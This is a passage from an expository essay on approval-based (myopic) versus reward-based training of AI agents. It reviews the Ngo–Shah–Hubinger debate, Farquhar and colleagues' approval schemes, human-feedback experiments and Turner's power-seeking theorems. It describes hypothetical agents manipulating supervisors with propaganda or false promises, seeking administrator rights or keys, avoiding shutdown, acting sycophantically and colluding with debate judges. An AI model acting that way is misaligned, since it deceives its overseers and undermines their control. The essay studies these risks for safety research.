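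This answers Turner's question, but it has nothing to do with manipulation. An accurate supervisor who approves of useful power makes no mistake, and the agent gets what the supervisor wanted it to have. Propaganda can mislead a supervisor without giving the agent any power. The outcome that people fear requires a supervisor who correctly sees that some power would be useful but is wrong about what the agent will do with it. That can happen, and it is the same partial knowledge that Filan and Lindner discussed, but it is a narrower danger than either of Ngo's examples suggests on its own.

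Turner had a separate objection to the formula that turns approval into reward. A supervisor could give every action a random score and stick to it. The formula would turn those scores into a reward function for which the resulting behaviour is optimal, but nobody would expect random behaviour to gain power. He concluded that an argument about approval has to use specific facts about how the supervisor computes it. Ngo's argument from valuable states does use such a fact, that a useful supervisor scores actions by their expected results. Without the formula, the argument depends entirely on that premise.

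### Shah's reply: judging without forecasting

Shah challenged this premise in his reply. By the end of the exchange, he thought the main disagreement was whether people can approve of actions on any basis other than an estimate of how good the consequences are.

Ngo held that people think in terms of outcomes by default. On his view, a supervisor who predicts where an action leads and then rates the result is calculating a reward function in their head and converting it into approval, so they might as well skip the prediction and look at what actually happens. Shah said this didn't match his experience at all. He thought people mostly follow habits and heuristics, and predict consequences only when they need to think about something new. For example, most people reject the idea of killing one person to save five others with that person's organs, and he didn't believe they usually reach that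 judgment by forecasting outcomes and rating them.

For example, a supervisor in the office might refuse the password request because assistants don't hold administrator rights, without considering how much tidier the file system would be if they granted it.

Ngo granted that people might be able to identify good steps of reasoning and reward an agent for them without working out where they lead, but he thought this would be very hard. He also allowed that a supervisor can judge immediately whether an agent is making a manipulative plan, though later evidence would help. For instance, if the plan changes greatly once the supervisor pays more attention, the original was probably manipulative. Discouraging bad thoughts also isn't enough by itself to make an agent good at anything.

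Habits and rules also cover mainly familiar actions, while Ngo was interested in agents that find new strategies. He challenged Shah to explain how anyone could supervise a task like Go to a superhuman level without assigning values to outcomes or benefiting greatly from seeing the results. Shah named iterated amplification and debate, which aim to make the overseer more capable than the agent it trains. In debate, the human judge and one AI debater together oversee the other debater. The agent may then surpass an unaided human without surpassing its overseer.

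Shah conceded that an overseer training a more intelligent agent would probably have to focus on consequences. Ngo said that he too had mostly been considering supervisors more intelligent than the agent, and that the answer would depend on what happens during amplification. Ngo's argument therefore largely holds for agents that are more intelligent than their supervisors. For other agents, its strength depends largely on how often a job requires power that a sensible rule forbids. A supervisor can forecast results when judging whether an action is useful and still apply a flat rule against gaining administrator rights. The agent then loses only the jobs that require those rights. If such jobs are rare, it can be nearly competitive and still learn not to ask for the password.

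### Hubinger's reply: training by imitation

Hubinger objected that Ngo's argument doesn't apply to imitative amplification, in which designers train a model to give the answer its supervisor would have given. The supervisor is again a human who can consult copies of the model. The training score measures only how far the model's answer is from the supervisor's. The supervisor may think hard about the consequences of their own answer but never evaluates the consequences of the model's.

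In the novel example, the supervisor writes their own next paragraph and the model scores well for matching it. An opening that prepares readers for propaganda scores well only if the supervisor would have written something similar, regardless of its effect on readers. Hubinger thus rejects the assumption that an agent can become good at long tasks only if somebody judges its actions by their results. Ngo called the point reasonable and added a note about it to his essay, but it didn't change his overall view because he didn't expect imitative amplification to be competitive with other machine learning techniques.

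Shah raised a different difficulty, that the supervisor presumably picks its own answers because it thinks they are good for long-term goals. Demski put this more sharply, saying he saw no significant difference between nonmyopic Q-learning (a standard algorithm that learns the Q-function from experience) and myopic training to imitate a Q-learning agent. Hubinger agreed that training an agent myopically on a Q-function is no different from ordinary Q-learning, but he thought an agent that internally imitates could still differ from one that internally optimises. An imitator will copy the original's odd habits, whereas an agent that simply pursues the reward will not.

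So imitation prevents imagined propaganda from raising a score, but the model may still gain power. A model that copies its supervisor well will request the administrator password whenever the supervisor would have.

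## What each way of training requires of the supervisor

Shah defended myopic training partly by arguing that people are better at giving approval than reward. Ngo thought that giving approval was far too much to expect of them. A supervisor who gives approval has to predict the results of actions and assign credit for them, but one who gives rewards only has to recognise a good result when it happens.

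### Predicting results and observing them

One of Ngo's examples is an agent that sends an email. In nonmyopic training, a supervisor who can't tell whether the email was good can give it a reward of 0 and wait. If a helpful reply arrives five steps later, the supervisor gives that step a reward of 10, and with γ = 0.9 the return for sending the email is 0.9⁵ × 10, or about 5.9. In myopic training, the supervisor has to decide how good the email is before anyone has answered it.

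The algorithm also needs a lot of experience to work out which actions led to a delayed reward. Suppose the agent tidied four folders while it waited for a reply to its email. The reply adds 9 to the return for tidying the last folder, which is more than it adds to the return for sending the email. The algorithm corrects for this by comparing many episodes. Once the email has been sent, the reply comes whether or not the agent tidies, so tidying does no better than usual, but episodes without the email bring no reply. Ngo said he would think better of myopic training if long-term credit assignment turned out to be a major bottleneck.

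An agent trained on approval doesn't have to work out which of its actions deserve credit, because the supervisor has already done so. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, point out that a discount factor of 0 reduces reinforcement learning to supervised learning, a generally easier problem in which a program learns to predict labels from examples. The drawback, they say, is that such feedback can teach an agent what to do in each state but not what the goal of the task is.

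Ngo's other example is AlphaGo, whose reward required only a simple program to check who had won. To train it myopically to the same standard, someone would first have had to understand the advantages of each of its moves, which Ngo thought would have delayed AlphaGo by years or decades. He concluded that a supervisor who gives approval must foresee every mechanism the agent is supposed to learn, and so must be more intelligent than the agent, perhaps by a significant margin.

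This probably goes too far, because judging an idea is often easier than having it. Lindner told Filan that he often recognises a great idea in a research proposal that he would not have had himself. He therefore expects that his feedback could train an agent to be much better at research than he is. Filan thought that a strong amateur would have scored AlphaGo's Move 37 low but that a top professional of the time might have scored it highly, and Lindner suggested having a team of experts debate the move. Lindner accepted that an agent trained this way would still not learn some exceptionally good moves. His optimism comes from experience with students, and nobody has run the Go experiment that Filan proposed.

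A supervisor's mistakes also matter less when the agent can undo them. In the comments on a blog post by Farquhar and colleagues, one reader worried that an agent using a computer would learn actions that look good to its judges but achieve nothing. The reply gave the example of an agent booking a restaurant table. Its supervisor isn't paying attention and approves a click on "Menu". The agent should now go back, and the supervisor is unlikely to repeat the mistake because they can see what has happened so far. The agent wastes some clicks but still books the table. The reply also recommended showing the supervisor the screen that follows each click, to catch simple errors. Ngo had thought that seeing the next state would add little, since the supervisor must look much further ahead anyway. It probably helps a lot with clicks, but after the agent sends an email, the next screen shows only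 that the email was sent.

Ngo noted that many consequences of an agent's actions appear within minutes, and that a supervisor can keep rewarding the agent after its release, for instance for the consequences of something it did a month ago. But if an agent makes plans that take years or decades, nobody can wait for the results, so the feedback has to include predictions under either way of training. Shah made the same point about a wait of 100 years. He wanted the human to make the predictions, perhaps with the agent's help, because he didn't trust an agent trained in the ordinary way to choose actions by what people consider good. The handicap that Ngo describes is therefore largest for jobs whose results arrive within minutes or months.

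### Scoring each action after the episode

Even with a one-step training algorithm, the supervisor can wait until the episode is over before scoring each action. Shah suggested this approach, and Ngo named it semi-myopic feedback. In the email example, the supervisor reads the reply before scoring the email, so they no longer have to predict it. They still have to assign credit by judging that the email led to the reply and the folders didn't. This is easy when there are only five actions, but it becomes much harder when there are five thousand.

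Shah considered this the fair comparison. Most modern reinforcement learning algorithms don't use the rewards until the episode ends, so a supervisor could wait until then and have the same information for either kind of feedback. Ngo had in mind the standard arrangement, in which the supervisor scores each step as it happens. After the exchange he edited his essay to separate the two cases and called semi-myopia an interesting direction that gives up less than strictly myopic training does.

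It also reintroduces the manipulation that Ngo warned Shah about. Suppose the agent emails a supplier, promising a large order that the firm can't afford, and the delighted supplier offers a discount. A supervisor who scores the email before the reply arrives has only the email to judge, and the promise is the most striking thing in it. After the reply, the supervisor also sees the discount, and may approve of the email and every step that prepared it.

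Ngo concluded that supporters of myopic training can't argue both that it is safe because the supervisor never sees where a long plan leads and that it is competitive because the supervisor can watch the whole episode. This holds for a supervisor who has been fooled, but one who notices the false promise can still mark the email down and give it no credit for the discount. Nonmyopic training would automatically pass the reward for the discount back to the email.

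### Making the supervisor stronger than the agent

If approval requires a supervisor who can foresee more than the agent, researchers could try to build one. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard question into easier ones and gives them to copies of the current model. To help judge the email to the supplier, the copies might work out what the firm can afford, what the email commits it to and how the supplier is likely to respond. The person combines the answers into a judgement that should be better than the person or the model could reach alone. Designers then train the next model on such judgements and use copies of it to answer the easier questions in the next round.

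Designers don't use the supervisor as the finished product because the person and the copies together are slow, while the trained model is fast. The agent never has to outdo its supervisor, but Shah pointed out that it can still find strategies that the supervisor could have found but hadn't.

In debate, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, and each has a reason to expose flaws in the other's case. Another reader of the blog post sketched how debate could supply approval for a model that reasons in many written steps. A person sees a problem, its intended solution, the reasoning so far and two possible next steps. Two AI debaters argue over the two steps, for instance by pointing out that an impressive one only rephrases a much earlier step, and the person chooses. The person should prefer several steps they can follow to one correct leap they can't. Another model learns to imitate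 the person's choices, and its scores become the approval. The scheme works only if the person and the debaters together are hard to fool. The reader thought this was a fairly safe assumption for systems below superhuman level that reason for less than a million tokens (words or pieces of words), but added that the debaters and the judge might collude if they are all copies of the agent.

Ngo agreed that iterated amplification was important but saw no reason for the stronger supervisor to give approval rather than rewards. A supervisor that gives rewards could correct an earlier misjudgement with a further reward. It could therefore put less effort into each evaluation, and he expected evaluation to use by far the most resources of any part of amplification. He also thought that a judge who hears a debate about actions would benefit greatly from seeing how the actions turned out. Amplification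 and debate thus make approval more feasible, but since they also help a supervisor who gives rewards, the reason to choose approval still has to be safety.

### Six ways to construct approval

The safety gained from approval depends on where the approval comes from. Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to construct it, roughly in order of decreasing safety and increasing dependence on what the agent achieves. The request for the administrator password illustrates most of them.

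1. The supervisor predicts how they themselves would finish the task, and approves an action if it would help them do so. They approve the password request only if they would know how to repair the file system with the password. This is one of the safest options and also the most restrictive, because it gives up every plan that the supervisor couldn't carry out.
2. The supervisor predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on, without watching what the agent does. A supervisor who can't repair file systems might now approve the request because the agent probably can. This gives up plans whose merits the supervisor can't see, and the supervisor also has to guess what the agent will do with the password. Farquhar and colleagues expect this to be the right approach in many cases and used it in their main experiments.
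3. The supervisor delegates the prediction to someone better at it, such as a research team or a prediction market. More plans can now win approval, but the supervisor may no longer understand why, which is the weakness Lindner saw in prediction markets. In the loan task, traders might forecast a high reward because they had noticed the hidden nationality.
4. The supervisor finishes the task in an accurate simulator, or in the real environment, and turns the reward they achieve into approval. This rules out any cheating that they would be very unlikely to complete, but gives up protection against cheating that they complete without realising it. The agent can learn to nudge them towards it, as the loan agent did when it steered a frozen model through the tone of its rewritten applications.
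5. The agent finishes the task in a simulator, and the supervisor scores the action by the results. If the simulator were perfect, the incentives would be similar to those of ordinary reinforcement learning. The protection that remains is that the agent has no incentive to exploit features of the real world that the simulator leaves out. Farquhar and colleagues remark that one could just as well use ordinary reinforcement learning inside the simulator.
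6. The supervisor lets the task play out in the real environment, observes the final reward and repeats the calculation that ordinary reinforcement learning would have made. The password request scores 8.1 again, and the method has no benefit left.

This ranking comes from reasoning about incentives, and Farquhar and colleagues leave testing the whole range in a realistic setting to future work. Ngo's objection, in which a supervisor runs another copy of a simulation to see how a novel turns out, describes approval based on the agent's own simulated results. That method is near the bottom of the ranking, and Farquhar and colleagues agree that it gives up most of the benefit. Semi-myopic feedback is also near the bottom because it depends on real results, although a person can still refuse credit to an action they dislike.

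The list ranks the options by how well they protect against cheating that the supervisor doesn't understand, not by how well they prevent power-seeking. Even under the safest option, a supervisor who would use the administrator password to repair the file system approves of the agent's request for the password, unless they count the agent's access to it as a drawback.

### What people do when they train an agent

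Experiments with human trainers are relevant to Shah's claim that people are better at giving approval than reward. In several, ordinary people press one key to praise a simulated robot and another to punish it, and researchers vary how the learning algorithm uses the signals.

Knox and Stone noticed that earlier projects of this kind had all discounted later feedback more heavily than usual. Several used discount factors between 0.7 and 0.9. One used 0.99, but its steps lasted only 5 milliseconds, so feedback one second later counted for about 13 per cent of its value. Knox and Stone's earlier system, TAMER, used 0. It learns to predict the trainer's feedback and takes the action that it predicts will get the highest feedback.

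Knox and Stone suspected that the reason was people's tendency to give more praise than punishment. Of 46 people who had trained TAMER agents, 45 had given more praise in total, including some whose agents played Tetris very badly. This causes trouble when an algorithm adds up future rewards. If a robot can walk in a circle and collect an average of 0.5 per step, then with γ = 0.99 the circle is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.99) = 50. Reaching the goal ends the episode and stops the praise, so the robot gets more reward by circling forever. Knox and Stone call this the positive circuits problem. The boat in CoastRunners got stuck in a similar loop, although its points came from a program rather than a person.

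They first tested the idea with recorded feedback from 19 people who had trained an agent on mountain car, a standard problem in which a car must rock back and forth between two hills to reach the top of one. They fitted a model to each person's feedback and trained new agents on the models with different discount factors (γ). With γ = 1, all 19 agents performed as badly as possible, and with γ = 0.99, 18 did. The agents collected more predicted praise per episode with γ = 1 than with γ = 0, even though they never reached the top. However, the original trainers had trained an agent that counted only immediate feedback, and they might have behaved differently with another kind.

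Knox and Stone therefore ran a second experiment in which 42 people, recruited online, each trained a robot live with one of five discount factors. The robot had to cross a grid of 30 squares by a route of at least 19 moves. Success fell steadily as the discount factor rose. The difference between discount factors of 0 and 1 was statistically significant (p = 0.0006), but the difference between 0 and 0.7 was not. Some trainers tried to adapt, and one whose robot had a discount factor of 0.9 reported that only the punishment key had any effect. Even so, 35 of the 42 models of the trainers' feedback contained at least one loop in which the robot would receive more praise than punishment.

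This is the best experimental support for Shah's view. The trainers' feedback was good enough to teach the task when the algorithm used it one action at a time. When the algorithm added the feedback up, a mild bias towards praise ruined the result, and the robot walked in circles. This fits Shah's argument that small errors do more damage in reward than in approval, although the robot did not gain power.

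Knox and Stone soon found a way around the problem. *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward* (2013) repeated the grid experiment with one change. When the robot reached the goal, it reappeared at the start and the algorithm treated everything as one unbroken task, so reaching the goal no longer ended the praise. In a task without an end, adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change which behaviour is best, so a trainer's general tendency to give positive reward should do no harm. With about 20 usable trainers for each discount factor, robots did about equally well at every factor below 1, and 0.99 had the highest rate of full success.

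Knox and Stone then examined what the successful robots had learned. They blocked the usual route just before the goal, leaving a longer way round. Of the 19 robots trained with γ = 0.99, nine still reached the goal. So did one robot trained with 0.9 and one trained with 1, but none trained with 0 or 0.7. In a second test, they started the robots from each of ten squares that were not on the best route, and 18 of the 19 trained with 0.99 reached the goal from all ten. Robots in different groups may have visited those squares more or less often in training, which makes the second comparison less reliable. Many of the farsighted robots had learned where the goal was, while the shortsighted ones had learned only a route to it. Ngo's complaint about competitiveness predicts this kind of difference.

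The repair worked less well under realistic conditions. The algorithm had updated its estimates for all 30 squares many times a second, which isn't possible in a large task. When Knox and Stone concentrated the updates on squares near the robot, as many practical algorithms do, the robot took an average of 272 steps to first reach the goal, up from 93. Praise had made the places it already knew look attractive, so it stayed near them. Knox and Stone still concluded that the greatest future benefits of learning from human feedback would come from farsighted agents, and that finding algorithms to train them in complex tasks was an open problem.

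Shah himself cited a different experiment, from *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017). The researchers asked people recruited online to train a virtual dog to walk to a goal quickly without crossing certain squares. After each step, the trainers moved a slider between −50 (a mild electric shock) and 50 (praise and treats). The researchers had programmed the dog in advance to behave badly, acceptably or well on its first two walks, depending on the group, and to take the same acceptable but roundabout route on the third. The average rating for the first step of the third walk was 9.8 if the dog had previously behaved badly, −18.3 if acceptably and −10.8 if well. Trainers therefore praised or punished the same action depending on what the dog had done before.

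MacGlashan and colleagues argue that such feedback resembles the advantage function, which measures how much better an action is than the agent's usual behaviour:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V(s) is the return the agent can expect from state s if it behaves as usual. In the office example, tidying a folder is worth 1 and requesting the password is worth 8.1. A third option, such as asking the administrator to make the repair, might be worth 5. If the agent nearly always tidies, asking has an advantage of 5 − 1 = 4 and deserves praise. If it nearly always requests the password, asking has an advantage of 5 − 8.1 = −3.1 and deserves a scolding. Once an agent always takes the best action, that action's advantage is 0, which would explain why trainers praise less as an agent improves.

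An advantage already includes an action's expected later effects, so it is a kind of approval. If people naturally give feedback of this sort, Shah is right that approval comes more easily to them than reward. But the experiment also counts against his suggestion that designers could treat approval as a fixed signal and fit it by supervised learning, because a trainer's approval of the dog's route was not fixed. A program that treats approval as fixed may mistake fading praise for disapproval and unlearn good behaviour, as MacGlashan and colleagues report happened with TAMER on a robot. Their algorithm, COACH, uses the feedback directly to adjust the agent's policy, and they prove that it reaches at least a local optimum when the feedback equals the advantage. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021), Ishaan Shah, David Halpern and colleagues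 found that COACH can behave suboptimally with advantage feedback and with two other kinds, and they proved that a modified version converges for all three.

Designers who train an agent from people's comparisons of two clips of behaviour often assume that people prefer the clip with the larger sum of rewards, and they fit a reward function on that basis. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox et al., 2023) considers the possibility that people instead prefer the clip with less regret, whose actions come closer to the best available. In that case the designers have learned the optimal advantage, Q*(s, a) − V*(s), where V* is the return from the best behaviour, and have mistaken it for reward.

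The mistake does little harm when the scores are exact. The best action in each state scores 0 and every other action scores less, so the same behaviour is best whether an agent looks one step ahead or adds up the scores. In the office, requesting the password scores 0 and tidying scores −7.1. But a fitted model has errors. If it scores a repeatable action at 0.1 instead of 0, an agent that looks one step ahead values the action at 0.1, while an agent that adds up the scores with γ = 0.99 values repeating it forever at 10. This brings back the positive circuits problem for the second agent.

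Ngo accepted that approval is more natural for tasks like those in the COACH paper, where the trainer knows what the agent should do and only has to push it in that direction. His doubts were about new strategies, where nobody knows the value of each action in advance. None of these experiments tests that case, because every trainer on the grids could see the goal and work out a good route to it. The robots also had no way to deceive their trainers or gain power over their situation.

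### Feedback after simulated results

People's immediate approval can also be worse than their later judgement. A sycophantic model, for example, tells users what they want to hear, so a user may score its answer highly, then act on it and regret it. Liang and colleagues (2025) propose hindsight feedback as a remedy, in which the supervisor sees a simulation of what follows from the model's answer before scoring it. If the office agent reports that it has repaired the file system, a supervisor who reads only the report may approve, but won't after also seeing a simulation of the next morning in which half the staff can't find their files.

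Farquhar and colleagues accept that sycophancy is a real problem and that their method can't solve it, because all the cheating happens within one step. They still advise against hindsight feedback for future superhuman systems, because it lets the results of longer plans back into the score. They would keep approval based on foresight and address cheating within a single step in other ways, such as giving the supervisor better tools.

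Lindner thought a simulation at least has an advantage over real hindsight. In Filan's story of the mildly toxic chemical, a supervisor who sees in a simulation that they will take the chemical and then approve of it has reason to be suspicious. Once they have actually taken it, they may not be in a state to object.

Hindsight helps most when an action looks good now but its bad effects show up later, and it does most harm when a bad action leads to results that look good. Hindsight can either help or harm the supervisor's judgment of the same action, depending on where the simulation stops. If the simulation of the email to the supplier stops at the reply, the supervisor sees a discount, but if it runs for another month, they also see an invoice that the firm can't pay.

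## Theorems on when approval and reward lead to the same power-seeking policy

Ngo argued against myopic training by showing algebraically that, for any approval function, there is a reward function under which ordinary nonmyopic training favours exactly the same actions. Turner and colleagues proved that, in environments with the right structure, most reward functions make gaining power optimal. Both results are correct, but together they don't prove that approval can't help prevent power-seeking.

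### Turning approval into reward

Write M(s, a) for the approval that a supervisor gives to action a in state s. Ngo's formula sets the reward for taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′ at

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ × (the largest M(s′, a′) over the actions a′ available in s′)

If s′ ends the episode, the second term is 0.

Under this reward, the approval function M is the optimal Q-function. Ngo's reward is M(s, a) minus γ times the largest M in the next state, and the equation for Q* adds the same amount back, so M satisfies the equation. When γ is below 1, M is the only solution. If the largest difference between two solutions were d, the equation would imply that d is at most γd, so d must be 0. The action with the highest approval is therefore also the action with the highest long-run return.

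Adding up the converted rewards over an episode shows what the nonmyopic agent gains and loses. Most of the terms cancel, and the return is

M(s₀, a₀) − γ × (shortfall at step 1) − γ² × (shortfall at step 2) − …

The shortfall at a step is the highest approval available there minus the approval of the action the agent took. After its first action, the agent can't raise its return and can only lower it through shortfalls, so it does best by taking the most approved action at every step.

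Calculating a single reward requires an approval value for every possible action in the next state. This is easy on a grid with four directions but hard when the next action is writing an email, because there are so many possible emails. Ngo accepted this but expected designers to be able to approximate the rewards very closely in practice. The conversion also undoes the supervisor's credit assignment, so Ngo agreed that myopic training would do better than nonmyopic training if designers made only this conversion.

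### Turning reward into approval

Farquhar and colleagues prove a result in the other direction, that myopic training with what they call ideal approval returns a policy that is optimal for the original task. A supervisor's approval of an action is ideal if it equals the expected value, under the task reward, of the state the action leads to, assuming optimal behaviour from then on. The immediate reward plus the ideal approval is Q*, so an agent that maximises the sum one step at a time picks the action with the largest Q* in every state, as an optimal policy does.

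Farquhar and colleagues present this theorem as an existence proof that their method can find the best policy for any task, given good enough feedback. The theorem also supports Ngo, because it implies that if the best policy for a task involves gaining power, a myopic agent with an ideal supervisor gains the same power.

An invented example illustrates both conversions. A delivery agent can either deliver one parcel, which earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode, or take a master key to the building, which earns 0, and then deliver ten parcels for a reward of 10. The discount factor γ is 0.9 in nonmyopic training and 0 in myopic training.

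| Training | Score for delivering one parcel | Score for taking the key |
|---|---|---|
| Nonmyopic, on the task reward | 1 | 9 |
| Myopic, on the task reward | 1 | 0 |
| Myopic, on approval equal to Q* | 1 | 9 |
| Myopic, on approval that marks the key down | 1 | −1 |

In the last row, the supervisor objects to the agent having the key, but would give the ten deliveries an approval of 10 if the agent already had it. Ngo's formula converts the approval of −1 for taking the key into a reward of −1 − 0.9 × 10 = −10. A nonmyopic agent trained on the converted rewards then values taking the key at −10 + 0.9 × 10 = −1, so it delivers the single parcel, as the myopic agent does.

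The converted reward works only for the discount factor used in the formula. With γ = 0.5, the formula gives a reward of −6 for taking the key. If the designers then trained the agent with γ = 0.9, taking the key would be worth −6 + 9 = 3, and the agent would take it.

Like the fixed penalty in the office example, a fixed converted reward can fail when the later reward is larger than expected. If the key opens every building in the district and the later deliveries earn 100, taking it has a return of −10 + 0.9 × 100 = 80 in nonmyopic training, but still scores −1 in myopic training. The conversion formula still works, because if the supervisor's approval of the later deliveries were 100, the converted reward for taking the key would be −91.

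The approval stays at −1 only if it doesn't depend on the key's predicted value. If the supervisor instead sets approval at the predicted value minus 10, it is 9 − 10 = −1 for ten parcels but 90 − 10 = 80 when the supervisor predicts a hundred, and the myopic agent takes the key too.

Farquhar and colleagues prove a second theorem for supervisors who, like real ones, are not ideal. Here the approval of an action is the value of the state it leads to if an expert, who may be far from optimal, takes over from there. The myopic agent then achieves at least as high an expected return as the expert from every state, because it chooses each action as if the expert would make all later choices, and it gets to choose this way at every step.

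In the parcel example, suppose that an expert with the master key would deliver only three parcels, for a reward of 3. Taking the key then scores 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, which is more than the 1 for not taking it. Once the agent has the key, it delivers ten parcels, for a return of 9 rather than the expert's 2.7. If the expert would deliver only one parcel with the key, taking it scores 0.9, so the agent doesn't take it. An agent can therefore learn to gain power that its supervisor would use badly, as long as the supervisor would do better with that power than without it.

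### Why optimal policies tend to gain power

Turner and colleagues keep the environment fixed and vary the rewards, which they attach to states and not to actions. They define the power of a state s as

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the best return the agent can get starting from s, and the average is over many possible reward functions. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for already being in s, which the agent can't change. The factor in front stops the number from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

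Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. A state the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. If the agent can either stay where it is or move to one other state and stay there, its power is 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws.

The theorems concern what "most" reward functions favour. Since there are infinitely many reward functions, "most" needs a definition. Turner and colleagues take a reward function and consider every way of shuffling its rewards among the states. One action tends to be optimal over another if, for every initial reward function, at least as many of the shuffled versions make the first action optimal as make the second optimal.

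The proof uses symmetry. Suppose one action leads to a copy of every option that another action leads to, plus some extra options. If a reward function favours the action with fewer options, swapping the rewards of the matching states produces a reward function that favours the action with more. Each reward function that favours fewer options is therefore paired with one that favours more, and the extra options can only increase the number that favour more.

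In a second invented example, an agent stands at a fork between two corridors, each one step long. The first leads to one room and the second to three, and the agent stays for good in whichever room it enters. The rewards for the corridors and rooms are drawn independently from the same distribution. An agent that cares only about the long run heads for the best of the four rooms, which is off the second corridor with probability 3/4. An agent rewarded only for the next state picks the better corridor, which is the second with probability 1/2.

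If the rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, the second corridor has a power of 3/4 and the first a power of 1/2, whatever the discount factor. The discount factor changes only how much this difference affects the agent's choice at the fork. The second corridor is optimal about 53 per cent of the time with γ = 0.1, 68 per cent with γ = 0.5 and 75 per cent with γ = 0.9. In this example, most of the tendency to choose the higher-power corridor is already present at γ = 0.5, which many designers would consider short-sighted.

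The theorem about keeping options open covers every discount factor from 0 to 1, but it guarantees only that the action with more options will win or tie the vote. It rules out a tie only for discount factors strictly between 0 and 1, and only under a further condition. With a discount factor of 0, as in myopic training, the two corridors tie.

Such exact copies are rare in complicated environments, so Turner and colleagues prove another theorem that needs much less symmetry. It applies only to agents that maximise their average reward over an endless future, which corresponds to γ = 1. These agents tend to end up in larger sets of final states. Shutdown is usually a single state that leads nowhere else, so they tend to avoid it.

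The paper's example is a moment in Pac-Man when going left gets the player killed by a ghost. That leads only to the "game over" screen, while the other directions keep thousands of outcomes available. Most reward functions over the game's states therefore make it optimal not to go left, although very few of them resemble the game's actual score.

This is the result that bears most directly on fears about AI systems that resist being switched off, but it doesn't apply to an agent with a discount factor (γ) of 0. It also doesn't fully cover ordinary nonmyopic training. Turner and colleagues show that if one action leads to strictly more power than another at γ = 1, it also does so when γ is close enough to 1. They leave the corresponding result about which action is optimal to later work. They only conjecture that agents with γ near 1 will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

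Gaining more power is also not always the best choice, even for a far-sighted agent. Turner and colleagues construct a small environment in which one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3. The action that leads to more power is optimal for only 1/3 of reward functions, because for most of them the agent can reach what it wants more directly. Power is an average over reward functions, so a few very good outcomes can raise it without changing which action is optimal for most reward functions.

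### Discount factors and the shape of the reward

A low discount factor doesn't guarantee any particular behaviour, because the reward function can compensate for it. Turner and colleagues show that for any reward function and any two discount factors strictly between 0 and 1, one can construct a new reward function that has the same optimal policies and state values at the second discount factor as the original has at the first.

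Ngo's trick works here with values in place of approvals. If V(s) is the optimal value of a state under the old reward and γ* is the new discount factor, one can set the new reward to

R′(s) = V(s) − γ* × (the largest expected V in the next state)

Values then satisfy the same equation as before, so the same actions are best. As γ* shrinks towards 0, the new reward approaches V(s). An agent that looks only at the next state can behave like a far-sighted one if its reward already includes that state's value. At the fork, the designers would base the second corridor's reward on the best of its three rooms, and the short-sighted agent would choose that corridor 3/4 of the time.

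The discount factor's effect on power-seeking therefore depends on where the reward comes from. If the reward comes from the task itself, as with a game score, lowering γ reduces the weight on the later benefits of power. If the designers adjust the reward to keep performance up, they may restore that weight.

Looking further ahead doesn't always improve a policy. Farquhar and colleagues give a three-step problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns a total of 91, while an agent that looks two steps ahead earns −91. Rewards of 1, −10 and 100 on one path and −1, 10 and −100 on the other would have this effect. The one-step agent compares 1 with −1 and takes the good path by luck. The two-step agent compares −9 with 9 and takes the bad one. An agent that looks all the way to the end always does at least as well as either, but short of that, a longer horizon can raise or lower the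 total. By the same logic, an agent with a somewhat longer horizon could pass up power that a more short-sighted one would gain by luck.

Simulations on small grids show how the distribution of power changes with γ. Researchers repeatedly assigned random rewards to the cells of a maze and calculated each cell's power from the optimal policies. With γ = 0.01, power was highest at junctions, lower in corridors and lowest at dead ends, and all junctions had about equal power. With γ = 0.99, power was concentrated in a few cells near the middle of the maze. One central junction was at most 7 steps from any other cell, while another junction with as many exits was at least 10 steps from the far corner. Only a far-sighted agent gains from the shorter distances. The same pattern appeared on an irregular grid of 220 cells.

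The researchers saw a hint that several far-sighted agents might compete for the same few central cells, but each simulation had only one agent. They computed the best policies exactly instead of training agents by trial and error, so the simulations illustrate the definition of power but give no evidence about which policies training would find.

### Where the argument from approval to power breaks

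Even if every approval function is equivalent to some reward function and most reward functions make gaining power optimal, it doesn't follow that most approval functions make gaining power optimal.

The first reason it breaks is that the two results concern different kinds of reward. Turner and colleagues use rewards that depend only on the state, whereas Ngo's converted reward can also depend on the action. Suppose the delivery agent can either ask the caretaker for the master key or take it from his desk without asking, and ends up in the same state either way, holding the key. A supervisor can approve of asking and disapprove of taking, but no reward on states alone can separate the two, because both actions lead to the same states. The state could be redefined to record how the agent got the key, but that would create a different environment, which would have to be checked again for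 the symmetry that the theorems require.

Most policies don't seek power, even though most reward functions favour gaining it. For example, the supervisor in Turner's objection, who scores every action at random, would give the second corridor the higher score 1/2 of the time, not 3/4.

The conversion formula explains the gap. Suppose the random scores are uniform between 0 and 1, γ is 0.9, and the agent has one possible action in the first corridor and three in the second. The average converted reward for entering the first corridor is 0.5 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.05. For the second it is 0.5 − 0.9 × 0.75 = −0.175, because the formula subtracts the discounted value of the best of three scores instead of a single score. The conversion therefore subtracts exactly what the extra options add to the agent's future value. Turner's theorems count how many reward functions favor each choice, among reward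 functions without this subtraction, whereas converted approvals generally include it.

An arbitrarily chosen approval function therefore gives no particular reason to expect power-seeking. But Ngo's supervisor scores actions by how much they help to reach valuable states. If that makes approval equal to the Q* of some reward on states, the theorem of Farquhar and colleagues applies and the myopic agent learns the optimal policy for that reward. The theorems about power then apply to that policy too. Even with a discount factor of 0, the myopic agent takes the second corridor 3/4 of the time.

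Suppose a supervisor deliberately departs from Q* by following it for everything except master keys, which they always mark down. Neither the theorem about ideal approval nor the vote among shuffled rewards then determines what the agent will do. That depends on the actual scores, as in the parcel example. The theorems also don't show that approval has to track value to be useful.

### Critics of the theorems

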